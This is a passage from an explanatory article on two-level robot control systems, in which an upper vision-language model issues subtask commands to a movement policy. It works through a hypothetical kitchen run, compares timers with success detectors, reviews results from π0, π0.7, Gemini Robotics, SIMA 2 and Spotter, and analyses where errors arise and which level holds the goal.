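Later upper models take images of the scene as input. *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) describes one that learned by imitation to predict the embedding of the next instruction from recent camera images. *Hi Robot* (2025), by Lucy Xiaoyang Shi and colleagues, is designed for open-ended requests. *Spotter* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hi Robot's upper model issues a command every second, or whenever the user speaks, to a policy fine-tuned to follow such commands. π0.5 uses PaliGemma to write its subtasks, and Gemini Robotics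 1.5 uses a fine-tuned Gemini model.

### One request, step by step

Ai and colleagues give "clean the kitchen" as an example of a whole task for π0.7 and "open the fridge door" as a subtask. The run below is a hypothetical one built from these two instructions. In it, the upper model looks at the kitchen every five seconds.

| Time | What the upper model sees | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | milk and a dirty cup on the counter, fridge closed | open the fridge door |
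| 5 s | door half open | open the fridge door |
| 10 s | door open | pick up the milk |
| 15 s | milk in the gripper | put the milk in the fridge |
| 20 s | milk back on the counter, after slipping | pick up the milk |
| 25 s | milk in the gripper | put the milk in the fridge |
| 30 s | milk on the shelf | close the fridge door |
| 35 s | door closed, cup still on the counter | put the cup in the sink |
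| 40 s | cup in the sink | none |

The check at 20 seconds matters most because a policy working alone may not detect that it has dropped something. In one run by Li, Zhao and colleagues, the gripper missed a lime in a pan, but the arm still moved toward the plate.

Instead of a fixed timer, Gemini Robotics 1.5 uses a *success detector* to decide when to replace a command. The detector checks whether the robot has carried out the command. If the fridge door were fully open after seven seconds, the detector would end the first command three seconds before the timer would. The upper model could also estimate in advance how long each command will take.

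Hu and colleagues compared all three methods in simulation. The success detector did consistently well, and the advance estimates did worst, probably because the policy's speed is hard to predict. For timers they recommend four to eight seconds, since robots with longer intervals ran out of time on tasks with several steps. Their detector had access to the simulator's internal state, which no real robot has, but it still worked well when they made it err at a moderate rate.

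In π0.7, the upper model runs while the robot moves. The policy carries out only the first 15 or 25 actions of each chunk before computing a new one, so a new command usually takes effect within about half a second.

### How much the upper model helps

The most informative early comparison is in *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024). A robot cleared a table, set a table and packed a shopping bag, with ten trials per task. It received either one command for the whole job, such as "bag the groceries", or step-by-step commands from a human expert or a second model. Compared with the single command, the human's commands improved performance significantly, and the model's commands improved it by less.

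They also tried the first two conditions with π0-small, a smaller policy that doesn't start from a pretrained image-and-text model. It gained nothing overall from the expert's commands because it followed them poorly. π0-small differs from π0 in both size and pretraining, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the different result. π0 may also have gained partly because the short commands resemble the segment labels in its training data.

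π0.7's upper model, which learned from the coaching sessions described earlier, receives the camera images, the task and the past instructions, and predicts the next instruction. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this model as with a live coach, although Ai and colleagues had collected no new movement data. What the upper model adds is mainly the order of the steps, which π0.7 lacked in the air-fryer case. But it had learned from coaching on these same tasks, so the result doesn't show that it can plan a task nobody has coached.

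Hu and colleagues report that their best two-level system for Gemini Robotics substantially outperformed both the policy alone and a simpler two-level design, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. The gains were largest on long tasks and tasks that required reasoning. Gemini 2.5 models wrote the instructions and Gemini Robotics On-Device policies carried them out, so the result doesn't cover the newer Gemini Robotics 2.

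The SIMA 2 agent runs on the small Flash-Lite model because it has to act quickly, so the team added the more capable Gemini Pro to instruct it. At regular intervals, Gemini Pro reviews the recent video, gives the agent an instruction and writes itself a summary to read at the next call. *SIMA 2* describes one run in which the pair built a campfire from a diagram and another in which they played a guessing game with the user, exploring the world to decide what to ask. The paper gives only demonstrations, with no success rates, so we can't say how much Gemini Pro added.

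An upper model can also make a robot perform worse. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested two systems on RoboCasa, the simulated household, both using the open model Qwen as the language model. In Harness VLA, an earlier system, the language model decides every step and calls the policy as one of its tools. In their own system, Spotter, the policy leads and the language model intervenes only when it detects an error.

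| Arrangement | Success with Cosmos Policy | Success with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 67.9% | 64.3% |
| Language model leads and can see the simulator's success condition | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Language model leads without seeing it | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Policy leads, language model repairs errors | 71.7% | 68.4% |

The middle rows use the same policy and language model. Hiding the success condition lowered the score by 6 to 9 percentage points, and the robot did worse than with no upper model. Much of an upper model's contribution therefore depends on whether it can detect that the task is done. Hiding the condition may matter less with stronger language models, and Harness VLA used more capable ones.

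### Wrong commands and commands not followed

A two-level system can fail because the upper model asks for the wrong thing or because the policy doesn't do what it asks. If each command is right with probability c, and the policy carries out a right command with probability f, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is

(c · f)ⁿ

With c = 0.98, f = 0.9 and five steps, this is 53%. A perfect upper model would raise it to only 59%, and a perfect policy to 90%.

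The upper model can also repeat a command that failed. If the second attempt worked 90% of the time, like the first, f would rise to 0.99 and the system would finish 86% of its tasks. But a policy that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. If repeating the command fixed only one failure in ten, f would be 0.91 and the system would finish 56% of its tasks.

Li, Zhao and colleagues measured a rate close to the pessimistic figure. They stopped π0.5 and Cosmos Policy right after failed grasps and asked a language model what had gone wrong and what to do differently. They then gave the policy that answer as its next instruction, for up to three rounds. Fewer than one failure in ten ended with the object in the gripper, only slightly better than letting the policy try again with different random numbers.

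They conclude that current policies don't adjust their behaviour to an instruction the way a language model would. That is probably part of the reason, especially for Cosmos Policy, which doesn't support instructions outside its training set. But the advice may also have been poor, because the language model saw only the current camera views. In a related test with similarly limited images, language models correctly told a successful recovery from a failed one only 51% to 53% of the time.

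Spotter avoids the problem because its language model repairs errors by directly commanding simple movements, such as lifting the arm or opening the gripper, instead of using words. It then returns control to the policy. When GPT-6 Astra made the repairs, with one worked example to learn from, π0.5 completed 25 of 30 trials on a real robot arm, compared with 16 of 30 alone. But on RoboCasa, a single repair fixed only about 10% to 20% of the errors.

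Hu and colleagues varied one component at a time, which gives indirect evidence about where errors arise. The size of the upper model made little difference as long as it reasoned before answering. A larger policy consistently improved results. The worst policy was a small one they had fine-tuned on demonstrations from the simulator used in the test, and it did especially badly on long tasks. They suspect that fine-tuning made it less able to follow slightly reworded commands. An upper model phrases commands in its own way, so a policy that needs familiar wording will often fail to carry them out.

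Wrong commands evidently occur too, and some must have come from the upper model misreading the scene. The system improved when that model first listed the objects and their positions in text, and improved further with information from the simulator about which objects were touching.

None of these studies counts the two kinds of error directly. The π0 comparison comes closest. Failures that remain when a human expert gives the commands come mostly from the policy, and the gap in performance between human and model commands comes mostly from the upper model. This split is rough because an expert may learn to avoid commands that the policy handles badly. A complementary test would keep the upper model and replace the policy with a person who steers the arm by remote control, sees only the commands and follows them literally. Any remaining failures would then be mostly due to the commands.

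### Which part holds the goal?

On one reading, the upper model has the goal and the policy is a set of skills. Hu and colleagues' framework suits this reading because it treats each command as an *option*, a reinforcement learning term for a skill that runs until a stopping condition is met. In the invented kitchen run, only the upper model has the goal of a clean kitchen, and it chooses each command by comparing the scene with that goal.

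This explains how π0.7 could complete new long tasks without new movement data, since it needed only a different sequence of commands. It also fits another SIMA 2 demonstration, in which the user said "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you", then "Go right", and the agent went left. Gemini Pro had to use the first instruction to interpret the second, and SIMA 2 presumably received only a command to go left.

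The other reading is that the policy still needs a goal for each step. "Put the milk in the fridge" doesn't specify how to move the joints, and the right movement depends on where the milk and the shelf are, so the policy has to work out the movement itself between commands. This reading explains why π0-small gained nothing from an expert's commands, and why π0.5 and π0.6 did poorly even when a person coached them through each step.

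These results show that the policy has to respond to its commands, but not that it treats them as goals, since a set of skills with reliable labels would respond too. The moved-target tests described earlier can distinguish goals from labelled skills, and they suggest that π0.5, at least after narrow fine-tuning, often reaches for where an object used to be. If someone moved the milk, repeating "pick up the milk" wouldn't help such a policy. The upper model would have to write a more precise instruction, such as "move the gripper to the right", and the policy would have to be able to follow it.

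In some designs, the division of work is less clear. π0.7's policy receives both the user's task and the current subtask, sometimes with a subgoal image, so the overall goal is available to both levels. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, a separate success detector checks whether a step is complete, so the policy could produce the right movement without representing the outcome at all.

For the same reason, a robot with an upper model can look more goal-directed than its policy is. In the kitchen run, the robot picked up the milk again after dropping it and stopped once the cup was in the sink. The upper model's checks every five seconds could fully explain both behaviors, even if the policy only selects among learned movements. To find out what the policy contributes, researchers would have to keep the command fixed while disturbing the scene.
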